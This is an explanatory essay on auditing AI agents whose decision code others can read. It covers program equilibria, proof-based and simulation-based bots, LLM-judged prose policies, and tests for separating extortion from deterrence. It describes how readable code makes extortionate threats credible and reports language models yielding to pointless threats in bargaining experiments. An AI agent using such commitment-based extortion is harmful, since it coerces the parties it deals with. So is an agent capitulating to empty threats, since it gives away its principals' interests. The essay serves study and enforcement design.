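# Auditing AI agents' decision procedures for conditional retaliation when agents can read each other's code

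## Agents that read each other's source code

Open-source game theory is the study of strategic situations in which agents can read one another's decision rules before they act. The agents may be programs or institutions. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give the example of one company reading another's bylaws. An agent whose rules are open to inspection can show what it will do, which people find hard when they bargain. If its code contains an instruction to cooperate with agents that cooperate, or to damage anyone who refuses a demand, the other side can check that instruction before deciding how to act.

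If agents can read such threats in each other's code, an outside body might be able to read them too and forbid some of them. The enforcer is the body that sets the rule and penalises violations, and the auditor is whoever inspects the code for the enforcer. The auditor inspects an agent's policy, which is the full rule by which the agent chooses its actions in every situation it might meet, including situations that never arise. Knowing why anyone believes a threat helps in judging whether an auditor could find one in a policy.

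### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists describe a situation by listing the players, the actions open to each, and a number, the payoff, for what each player gets under every combination of actions. With two players and two actions apiece, a small table holds all of it. The most famous such table is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences. Each player either cooperates or defects. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, set the payoffs as follows, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

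| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and Column can reason the same way, so both defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

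*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a version with computers, in which two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open their space than if neither does, but each does best by keeping their own closed while the other's is open. Promising to open it changes nothing, because each programmer still does better by breaking the promise.

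### Why a costly threat is hard to believe

Threats have a similar problem. Suppose one agent can attack another, which would lower the attacker's payoff by 1 and the target's by 5, and it demands a payment of 3 not to attack. If the target refuses, the attacker gets −1 by attacking and 0 by backing down, so it will back down. The target can work this out beforehand, so it has no reason to pay.

The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict among AI systems makes this point using subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter version of Nash equilibrium. It requires the players' choices to form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that play could reach, including the part that begins when the target refuses. Under that standard, nobody carries out a one-off threat of this kind. The agenda also lists reasons someone might still do so. A threatener who meets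 the same parties repeatedly can build a reputation by carrying out its threats, and people in experiments often punish others at their own expense, for instance by rejecting an unfair split of money even though they then get nothing.

The classic workaround is commitment. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) observed that someone who threatens mutual harm never wants to carry out the threat but may strongly want to be bound to do so, because the benefit comes from making the threat. As Schelling put it, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

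The essay illustrates this with the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. Saying "$16,000 and no more" doesn't bind the buyer, and the seller knows it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000 for the house or forfeit $5,000. Paying $17,000 would now leave the buyer $2,000 worse off, so the buyer will refuse to go higher, and the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house.

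Schelling says the other side has to see the commitment for it to work. Its terms should refer to overt acts and leave as little as possible to judgment, because a target who spots a loophole will expect the threatener to use it. No one should be able to cancel the commitment either, because the seller of the house might pay the holder of the bet a modest sum to release the buyer. Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations had no simple, universal way to bind themselves like this.

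Readable code comes close to being one, provided the code controls what the agent does. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda describes two robots that each press a button to register a move, and notes that unless someone verifies that the program controls the robot's finger, the press may not match the program's output.

Under Schelling's conditions, a threat must be precise and visible to its target to work, so an auditor who sees what the target sees should have a fair chance of finding it. But an effective threat leaves little trace in behavior, because the more certain the punishment, the less often anyone has to inflict it. An auditor who only watched the attacker and the target above would see payments of 3 and no attacks, which is also what ordinary trade looks like. To find the threat, the auditor has to learn what the attacker would have done if the target had refused.

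### Games played by programs

Tennenholtz formalized commitment by code. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the text of the other programs and outputs an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, and the payoffs are those of the original game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that no player can gain by replacing only its own program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the same definitions to study language models, and attributes the new possibilities in these games to credible commitments that rest on inspecting an opponent's code.

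The construction exploits an old fact about computers, which Tennenholtz credits to John von Neumann: a program is a list of instructions and also a file that other programs can read. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players submit this:

```
if other_program == my_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Row submits any other text, the texts no longer match and Column's program defects. Row's payoff is then in the right-hand column of the table, where the most it can get is 0. Row would get 3 if it defected while Column cooperated, but no program Row can submit produces that outcome, because Column's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and that copy also cooperates. The same reasoning applies to Column, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

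The line after "else" is a retaliation clause, which is a part of a policy that harms another agent if that agent acts, or would act, in a given way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent loses nothing by carrying out this clause, since defecting is the better move against a defector anyway. The code's role in that game is to make the promise to cooperate believable.

In the attack game, readable code makes the attacker's threat believable. The attacker can submit a program that attacks unless the target's program is exactly "pay". The target then chooses between losing 3 and losing at least 5, so "pay" is its best reply, and the attacker collects 3 without spending the 1 that an attack would cost. The attacker can't do better by switching programs either. Without readable programs, the target would have refused and kept its money.

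Letting agents read each other's code does not remove the equilibria of the original game. Two programs that always defect are still a program equilibrium, and Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every Nash equilibrium in which the players do not randomise carries over to the program game.

The idea predates Tennenholtz's paper. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard (1988) with introducing it in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. As that article went to press, Howard added a note saying that R. P. McAfee had reached the result independently in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard also addressed how a program can contain enough of its own text to recognise a copy of itself, a puzzle hidden in the four-line version, and printed a working example in BASIC.

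Howard also imagined a tournament between five copies of this self-recognising program and five programs that always defect, in which each program plays every other once. His payoffs were slightly different from those above (2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection). A self-recognising program earns 2 against each of the four other copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. A defector earns 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9.

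Howard also saw that adding a few extra spaces to the program, and adjusting its stored copy to match, produces a program that behaves the same way but no longer matches the original's text, so the two defect against each other. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) call such equilibria extremely fragile for this reason. Later designs replace the comparison of texts with proofs about the other program or simulations of it.

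### The folk theorem for program games

Text comparison can support far more than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz's main result is that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and gives every player at least its threat point. This is called a folk theorem, after similar results about games that the same players repeat many times. Cooper and colleagues also point to an earlier treatment by Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*. A set of payoffs is feasible if some combination of the players' actions produces it, where each player may randomise independently of the others. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold it when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 0, because a player whose opponent defects can defect in return. For the target in the attack game it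 is −5.

The proof uses a longer version of the four-line program. To sustain a given outcome, every player submits the same program, which lists each player's part in that outcome and the actions the others can take to hold that player to its threat point. The program compares every other player's program with its own text. If they all match, it plays its part in the outcome. If one player's program differs, it plays its part in punishing that player. A player who deviates alone therefore gets no more than its threat point. The chosen outcome gives it at least that much, so it gains nothing by deviating.

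The proof covers only the payoff of the player being punished. It doesn't show that the other players would want to carry out the punishment, which may be very bad for them. The attacker's spoken threat failed because of this same problem. The program game avoids it by assuming that the programs run as submitted, so nobody can reconsider after a refusal.

The theorem also allows unfair outcomes. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players submit a program under which Column always cooperates, while Row cooperates with probability 0.4 and defects otherwise. Row expects 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6, and Column expects 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2. Column would prefer the 2 it gets from full cooperation, but if it submits any other program, Row's program defects and Column gets at most 0. Column therefore does better by accepting 0.2. The theorem allows the attacker's toll of 3 for the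 same reason, since −3 is better for the target than −5.

An auditor cannot tell from a retaliation clause alone whether it serves extortion or deterrence, because the punishment is the same in both cases. "If your program differs from mine, defect" sustains payoffs of 2 each, but it also sustains 2.6 for one agent and 0.2 for the other. Distinguishing the two requires a baseline, meaning what the other agent would have had without the demand or the threat, which the theorem does not provide.

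It also doesn't determine which of the many equilibria the players will reach. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) regard this as a real difficulty in *A commitment folk theorem*, because two parties with so many possible contracts are unlikely to sign the same one unless they talk first. Schelling's essay suggests that such talks might favour whoever makes the first firm offer, since that offer wins when anyone can make an absolute commitment and everyone recognises it.

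Kalai and colleagues study commitment devices in general, including lawyers and newspaper advertisements as well as programs. They let players randomise over which device to submit, which enlarges the set of outcomes. In one of their examples, the best equal payoff rises from 3⅛ each under Tennenholtz's theorem to 5 each. Their devices are voluntary, so every player can still play the original game uncommitted. They also briefly raise the possibility that someone might design the set of permitted devices so that only efficient outcomes, or only "fair" ones, can arise, which is close to the enforcer's job.

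In their retail example, two shops post pricing rules in Friday's paper, and the newspaper (or some legal entity) checks before printing that the rules lead to definite prices. The rule "We will undercut any competitor by $50" fails because two shops that both posted it could never have consistent prices. An enforcer against extortion would also test the rules for harm.

A blanket ban on conditional punishment would be a poor way to do this, though, so the enforcer needs to distinguish between retaliation clauses. If the last line of the four-line program is changed to "cooperate" to remove the punishment, the program always cooperates, and any defector can exploit it for 3. If programs may not respond to one another at all, the players are back in the original Prisoner's Dilemma and get 0 each.

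### What an audit would involve

An audit would take as input the agents' policies, a description of the game (who can do what, and with what payoffs), and a baseline set by the enforcer. The auditor would look for every branch in which an agent's action depends on what another agent does, or on what that agent's code shows it would do. For each branch, the auditor would work out how much worse off the other agent is than under the baseline, and what it has to do to avoid that harm. The output would be a list of findings, each with a trigger, a harm and a demand. It would also note any parts of the policy that the auditor could not resolve and include evidence that the program inspected is the one now running. For the attack game, the trigger is any program other than "pay", the harm is 5 against a baseline of 0, and the demand is 3. For the four-line program, the trigger is any program whose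 text differs from its own, and the harm is 2 if the baseline is mutual cooperation and 0 if it is mutual defection.

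## How transparent programs punish one another

The four-line program that compares texts is easy to audit but fragile, since a stray space triggers its punishment. Later designs respond to what another program does, regardless of its text, and put the punishment in less obvious parts of the code.

### Punishing by default

One design relies on mathematical proof. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects unless it can prove that the other program cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

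```
DupocBot(other):
    search for a proof, at most k symbols long,
        that "other" cooperates with DupocBot
    if the search finds one:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

The proofs use Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) or an extension of it. Every program corresponds to a number, so a statement about what a program does can be written as a statement about numbers. The budget k ensures that the search ends.

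DupocBot's search fails against DefectBot, a program that always defects, because the axioms prove only true statements and "DefectBot cooperates" is false. DupocBot therefore defects. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, if k is large enough for the search to find the short proof that CooperateBot cooperates. No program can exploit DupocBot, because DupocBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will do the same.

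Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other once k is large enough, but this result is harder to work out. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Such a proof would seem to need a proof about a proof, and so on without end, in which case both searches would run out and both copies would defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two copies would do, around 95% expected them to defect.

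DupocBot cooperates with its copy because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, for any statement P, a formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. Here, P is "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If P has a proof within the budget, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. The system can prove this from DupocBot's code, so it can also prove P. Both programs find that proof and cooperate.

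Critch and colleagues outline why the theorem holds in this case:

1. Construct a sentence, Ψ, with the meaning "if Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Sentences correspond to numbers too, which is how a sentence about numbers can refer to itself.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical computation, so the system can also prove that Ψ has a proof. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
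3. Both programs cooperate whenever such a proof exists. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is just what Ψ asserts, so this reasoning is itself a proof of Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, step 2 supplies a proof that both programs cooperate, and the searches find it.

DupocBot needs a version of the theorem that tracks proof length. Critch published this version in 2019. It guarantees cooperation for every k above some threshold but doesn't give the threshold's value. Duclaux and colleagues proved it for one fully specified formal system and checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

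DupocBot's only harmful instruction is its last line, which runs when a search finds no proof that the other program will cooperate, so an auditor will not find a specific offence in the code. The line harms programs that defect, but it also harms a program that cooperates if its code is too complicated for a short proof of its cooperation to exist. Critch and colleagues count this as a merit, because it rewards programmers for writing code that others can verify. The trigger for retaliation is therefore the lack of a proof of cooperation within k symbols, and changing k changes which programs are punished.

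*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes PrudentBot, a relative of DupocBot that cooperates only after a second proof that the other program is likely enough to defect against DefectBot. PrudentBot's code also ends with "else: defect", but its main purpose is to defect against programs that cooperate with everyone, so the line harms those programs as well as defectors. An auditor can tell PrudentBot from DupocBot only by working out which programs fail the tests above that line.

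### Naming the offence

CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses the default:

```
CupodBot(other):
    search for a proof, at most k symbols long,
        that "other" defects against CupodBot
    if the search finds one:
        defect
    else:
        cooperate
```

CupodBot looks like the gentler program, since it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. But Critch and colleagues point out that when its proofs are limited to k = 10 characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot will defect is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

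Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other when k is large, even though CupodBot punishes only proven defection. Two copies of the program that punishes by default cooperate. To see why CupodBot defects, let P now be "CupodBot defects against its copy". If P has a short enough proof, CupodBot finds it and defects, which makes P true. By Löb's theorem, P has such a proof, so both copies defect.

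Critch and colleagues could not settle what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. They conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but their argument is incomplete. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other, so the two should take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. But swapping the words in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker, which might treat the two actions differently.

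In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues proved the conjectured outcome, for every budget k, in a formal system that treats the two actions alike. One action is coded as 0 and the other as 1, but no axiom specifies which is which. Swapping the actions throughout any proof therefore produces another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs' searches succeed or fail together. DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1. CupodBot is punished even though it cooperated, because DupocBot found no proof that it would.

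A program can defect against everyone even when its code appears to punish only exploiters. Critch and colleagues also describe a program, DIMCID, that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". They claimed, as an easy example, that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that with a large enough budget it defects against every program. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so "if I cooperate, the other program defects" is true whenever DIMCID defects. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore give DIMCID the proof it is looking for, and it would defect. Löb's theorem turns this loop into an actual proof. An auditor who relied on the wording of the condition would record a limited response to exploitation, although the program is in effect DefectBot.

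### Copying a simulation

A program can also run the other program and see what it does. The simplest version, which runs the other program against itself and copies the result, never finishes when it meets its own copy, because each run starts another. In 2019 Oesterheld fixed this by adding a small probability, e, of cooperating straight away:

```
FairBot(other):
    with probability e:
        cooperate
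    otherwise:
        run "other" against FairBot
        do what "other" did
```

When two copies meet, each level of simulation has probability e of being the last. The number of levels averages 1/e, and the probability that the chain of simulations continues past n levels is (1 − e)ⁿ, so the chain ends with probability 1. With e = 0.1, the average is 10 levels, and only about 0.5% of chains go past 50. The last copy cooperates, the copy that ran it does the same, and so on up to the two original programs.

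Because of the random step, DefectBot gets 3 from FairBot with probability e and 0 otherwise, an average of 3e. Cooperating with FairBot yields 2, which is better than defecting as long as e is below 2/3.

FairBot punishes another program by copying that program's action, so the word "defect" does not appear in its code. An auditor searching for harmful instructions would pass over the line "do what 'other' did", so the auditor has to test the program against opponents that behave in different ways. The line above it runs "other" against FairBot, so FairBot copies how the other program treats FairBot. If that line ran "other" against CooperateBot instead, the program would punish the mistreatment of a third party.

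FairBot responds in the same way to any two programs that behave alike, even if their code is worded differently. Oesterheld proves that it also cooperates with DupocBot, which is built on different principles. DupocBot cooperates if it can prove that FairBot will, and FairBot copies DupocBot, so Löb's theorem applies again. PrudentBot, however, may defect against FairBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability e, so PrudentBot defects against FairBot if it requires a probability of defection against DefectBot higher than 1 − e. PrudentBot's rule can therefore punish FairBot for a feature that only keeps the simulation from running forever.

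### Whom to punish when there are three players

Cooper and colleagues explain that FairBot's method breaks down with three or more players. With three players, a program simulates the two others with probability 1 − e, and each of those simulations may start two more. If e is below 1/2, each simulation starts more than one new simulation on average, so the total can grow without limit.

Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, keeps the number of simulations from exploding but makes it hard to assign blame. In one example, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives each of the three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can cooperate, or punish one of the other two by moving 3 from that player to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 cannot tell which of the two to punish, because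 player 2 may have defected unprovoked or may be punishing player 3 for defecting in a deeper simulation.

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers:

```
rounds = how many shared random numbers come
         before the first one below e
for each earlier round:
    run every program on a shortened sequence
    record what each program did
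if no one has defected:
    cooperate
else:
    punish whoever defected first
```

Shortening the sequence places the simulated programs in an earlier round, and programs in the earliest round act without simulating anyone, so the process ends. The records form a history that shows player 1 who defected first. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting, but it loses 3 if player 1 punishes it and another 3 if player 3 stops cooperating. The programs repeat many simulations, but they can store and reuse the results, which keeps the expected running time finite.

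With the shared numbers, such programs can sustain any feasible set of payoffs in which each player gets strictly more than its threat point. Without them, simulation cannot support every outcome that text comparison can. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who can split 30 gold pieces evenly. A pirate's program can defect at random in a way that its opponents' simulations sometimes miss, and in one case this raises the pirate's expected share from 10 pieces to at least 10.65. In the example with players 1, 2 and 3, full cooperation is an equilibrium even without shared numbers, because each player's action adds to or subtracts from the others' payoffs independently.

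An auditor can read this design more easily than FairBot because the offence and the penalty are together in the last lines, separate from the code that runs the simulations. The shared-randomness version can also punish a less obvious offence, the use of private random numbers. When a simulated program uses them, the history records that fact instead of the program's action. The punishing rule can then penalise an agent for making itself unpredictable, whatever it goes on to do.

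### Policies written in prose

All these designs assume that programs can analyse each other reliably, which has proved difficult in practice. In 2013, users of the forum LessWrong held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each entry could read its opponent's source code. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that ran its opponent against a specific program that always cooperates, and cooperated only if the opponent cooperated in that run. Some of the 21 entries used intricate strategies, but the top three ignored the opponent's code and acted at random.

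In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) gives that result as one reason to replace programs with plain English. Each player submits a short document describing how it would treat others. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with a recipient or takes everything. A language model reads both documents and determines what the dictator's rule requires. Every strategy acts as dictator towards every strategy, including a copy of itself, so nine strategies produce 81 decisions.

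The payoffs rise more slowly as the amounts grow. Sharing gives each side 3.43, while taking gives the dictator 4.11 and the recipient nothing. Taking therefore gains the dictator 0.68 and costs the recipient 3.43, about five times as much. This table gives all nine strategies and, in its third column, the full set of decisions by Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Glass used as judge:

| Strategy | Rule | Takes from | Total payoff |
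|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with Mirror | Selfish | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share only with cooperative strategies that are not overly generous | Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability, Intelligence, Generous, Selfish | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat the recipient as it would treat someone who always shares | Cooperation coalition, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence, Selfish | 57.65 |
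| Conditional cooperator | Share with strategies that reciprocate | Generous, Selfish | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Share with strategies that seem cooperative or kind | Selfish | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Share if copies of the recipient would share with each other | Selfish | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | Share if the recipient's decisions depend in a complex way on whom it faces | Generous, Selfish | 52.86 |
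| Generous | Always share | No one | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always take | Everyone | 40.43 |

Selfish comes last because only Generous shares with it. Mirror narrowly beats Cooperation coalition. Mirror shares five more times, losing 0.68 each time, but another strategy shares with it one more time, gaining it 3.43.

Two more models judged the same 81 pairings. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with Opus on 78, and those two agreed with each other on 76. (A safety filter wrongly blocked eight of Fable 5's judgements, so another Claude model made those.) All five pairings on which the models disagreed involved borderline questions about how a strategy treats third parties, such as whether Anti-exploiter is generous enough to selfish strategies to deserve punishment. The judges were therefore least consistent about who deserves punishment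 for their treatment of others, which an auditor would especially need to know. The nine documents were also short, totalling about 500 words, and none tried to disguise its rule, so the high agreement is weak evidence of how models would judge a long policy written to mislead them.

The judge also resolves a case that the documents leave open. When Mirror meets its own copy, "share if the other would share with me" is consistent with both sharing and with both taking. Löb's theorem settles the equivalent question for DupocBot, and the random cooperative step settles it for FairBot, but nothing in Mirror's text does. The judge chooses sharing, and Glass suggests that this is the right reading because the author evidently intended it. A different judge could choose taking without contradicting the document, so an auditor of a prose policy needs to know which model will interpret it as well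 as what it contains.

The harmful part of a prose policy can also be far from its decision rule. Cooperation coalition's definitions count any strategy that won't share with it as "selfish", and any strategy that shares with selfish strategies as "overly generous". Its rule is to take from both kinds, which sounds like a response to bad conduct when read without the definitions. Chivalry's document doesn't mention taking. It directs the judge to apply the recipient's own strategy as if facing someone who always shares, so the punishment comes from the other side's policy, as it does with FairBot.

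### Two norms that punish each other

Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both address a weakness in ordinary reciprocity. In a group where everyone reciprocates, someone who always shares does just as well as the rest, so nothing keeps unconditional sharers from becoming common. Each one increases what a selfish newcomer can gain from the group.

Cooperation coalition punishes those who subsidise exploiters, which includes anyone who always shares. Chivalry protects those who always share by punishing anyone who takes from them. Each strategy therefore treats the other as an offender. Both share with their own copies and take from Selfish, but they also take from each other, which lowers their combined payoff by about 5.5 compared with sharing.

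Glass also modelled a population in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common. When the model responded strongly to differences in payoff, the population could settle in two ways. In the first, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator each made up about a third, and Generous all but disappeared. In the second, Chivalry survived along with Mirror, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous. Of 2,000 random starting mixtures, 79.6% led to the first outcome and 20.4% to the second. Total payoffs in the two differed by only 0.3%, because nearly everyone left in either population shares with nearly everyone else.

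Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both contain retaliation clauses, and neither demands a toll for itself, but they differ in what they require of others. Generous would have to stop sharing with Selfish to avoid punishment by Cooperation coalition, while Cooperation coalition would have to stop taking from Generous to avoid punishment by Chivalry. This difference matters for an enforcer, and an auditor who recorded only that each strategy takes from the other would miss it.

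### What a ban on punishment would remove

Duclaux and colleagues measured how much cooperation depends on punishment among eight programs that can read each other fully. Besides CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, they included four programs that simulate their opponents:

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | Run the other program against CooperateBot and copy its action |
| DBot | Run the other program against DefectBot and do the opposite |
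| OBot | Cooperate only if the other program cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defect if the other program cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperate if it cooperates with CooperateBot or with a helper program that copies its opponent |

DBot and EBot punish programs that are lenient towards defectors, somewhat as Cooperation coalition does. OBot instead punishes programs that refuse to cooperate with a defector.

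Each player chooses one of the eight programs, possibly at random. Duclaux and colleagues found all the equilibria, which fall into three groups:

- **Full cooperation.** Both players always cooperate and get 2 each. They use DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both.
- **Partial cooperation.** In this group's single equilibrium, each player chooses CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with 1/3 and EBot with 1/6. Both cooperate with probability 11/18, and each expects a payoff of 1.5.
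- **Full defection.** Both players always defect and get 0. They use DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. Neither DefectBot nor OBot can exploit DupocBot, so choosing it often enough deters the other player from switching to them. Suppose your opponent chooses CooperateBot with probability a, TitForTatBot with probability b, and DupocBot otherwise. You get 2 if you cooperate, so in equilibrium switching can't give you more than 2. DefectBot exploits only CooperateBot and gets 3a on average, so a can be at most 2/3. OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and 0 from DupocBot, so 2a + 3b can be at most 2. When a is 2/3, b can be at most 2/9, which leaves at least 1/9 for DupocBot. If a is smaller, DupocBot's probability must be higher.

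Cooperation also spread when the researchers simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common. All 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. When the researchers added two hostile programs, one of which cooperates with every program except DupocBot, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. Two outcomes among the original eight programs, DupocBot against DBot and against EBot, depend on an open question about proof lengths. If the answer is not the one assumed in these results, the fully cooperative equilibria stay the same and 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation.

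How much DupocBot matters depends on which other programs are available. When Duclaux and colleagues added a close relative that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's, that program also appeared in fully cooperative equilibria. But such an equilibrium still needs some program that resists both kinds of exploitation. If an enforcer removed only DupocBot from the original eight, the other seven would have no fully cooperative equilibrium, given their payoffs against one another. A rule that allowed punishment only for proven offences would do this, since it would remove DupocBot and keep CupodBot.

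A broader ban, on all conditional punishment, would remove the six of the eight programs that defect or cooperate depending on the other program. Only CooperateBot and DefectBot would remain, which is the original Prisoner's Dilemma again. The same ban in Glass's game would leave only Generous and Selfish. Taking would always yield 0.68 more than sharing, so players who cared only about their own payoffs would all choose Selfish. Each would get 4.11 from a pair of encounters, one as dictator and one as recipient, instead of the 6.87 that mutual sharing gives.

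A selective ban could do less damage. DBot, OBot, EBot and CupodBot appear in none of the fully cooperative equilibria among the eight programs, so an enforcer could remove all four and leave those equilibria intact.

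## Telling extortion from deterrence in a conditional policy

To ban some punishments and keep others, an enforcer needs a definition that an auditor can apply to any policy. Part of a policy is a retaliation clause if it meets three conditions:

1. What the policy does to another agent depends on what that agent does, or on what its code shows it would do.
2. In at least one case, this dependence leaves the other agent below its baseline.
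3. The harm serves to change the other agent's choice.

US employment law has a similar test. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) breaks retaliation into a protected activity (such as complaining about discrimination), a materially adverse action by the employer, and a causal connection between the two. The EEOC also holds that an employment policy can be unlawful before anyone has exercised a right, if it discourages people from doing so. An auditor of code likewise needs to be able to flag a threat that has never been carried out, because an agent doesn't have to carry out a threat that works.

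### Applying the three conditions

The first condition excludes an agent that strikes everyone it meets. Such an agent does damage but gives nobody a reason to comply, since it strikes them either way. In *Commitment and Extortion*, Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007) argue more generally that threats and promises have no strategic use unless they are conditional. The economist Joseph Harrington defines collusion as a scheme of rewards and punishments between sellers, which likewise depend on how each seller behaves.

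For the second condition, the auditor has to measure harm by the target's payoff, because the harmful act may look innocent. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) describes an extorter who demands a fee and commits to rewarding a third party for choosing an action that hurts the target if the target declines. For instance, an agent might demand money from a shop and, if the shop refuses, pay its supplier to sell elsewhere. An auditor who searched this policy for attacks would find only the payment to the supplier.

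It also matters whose payoff the auditor uses. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, define a threat as an announcement that, unless an agent gives something up, the threatener will do something harmful in which it otherwise has no interest. In one of their examples, a rival tells a business owner's AI agent to suspend a campaign, or the rival will spend $100 on negative ads. To protect against this, the owner can give the agent a surrogate goal, such as minding the rival burning $100 exactly as much as it minds the ads. The rival can then threaten to burn the money, and if it follows through, the owner loses nothing. (Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in agents' instructions that leaves none of their owners worse off.)

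An auditor who counted only harm to owners would not flag the threat to burn money, even though it extracts the same concession as the threat to run ads. Measuring harm by the threatened agent's goals avoids this mistake. But an agent could then claim that almost anything harms it, so an enforcer would want owners to declare their agents' surrogate goals in advance.

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. In preliminary experiments, even strong language models often gave in to these as much as to real threats, so the researchers added instructions not to. A policy can therefore extract money from a gullible agent even if it has no retaliation clause.

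The third condition is the hardest to apply because code doesn't record motives. One test is to delete the harmful branch and see whether the other agent's best choice changes. If A's policy is "strike if refused" and deleting the strike changes B's best choice from paying to refusing, the strike serves to make B pay. Another test uses the definition of a threat as something the threatener would otherwise have no interest in doing. If striking would leave A worse off apart from its effect on B, that effect is the strike's only purpose.

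The cost test can easily give the wrong answer. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a LessWrong post, imagines someone who enjoys blowing up cars and demands $10,000 to leave yours alone. This is plainly blackmail, even though the blackmailer would enjoy carrying out the threat. The test would also miss the four-line program from the Prisoner's Dilemma, since defecting against a defector scores higher than cooperating with one.

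The deletion test handles both cases, but it also flags clauses that influence others only as a side effect. A shop that lowers its prices when a rival opens nearby, because the lower price is then more profitable, also discourages the rival from opening. An auditor should therefore use the deletion test to find clauses, and report how much carrying out each one reduces the agent's own payoff as evidence of the clause's purpose.

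### The same game twice

A clause can meet all three conditions and still be legitimate. To see why, take the attack game again and call the attacker A and the target B. A demands 3, and a strike costs A 1 and B 5. With A's payoff first, their policies lead to these results:

| | B concedes | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A strikes if refused** | 3, −3 | −1, −5 |
| **A never strikes** | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

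The game has two equilibria in which neither side randomises. One is the toll that readable code makes possible, where A's policy is "strike if refused" and B concedes. In the other, A never strikes and B always refuses. B would lose 3 there by conceding, and A would lose 1 by switching to "strike if refused".

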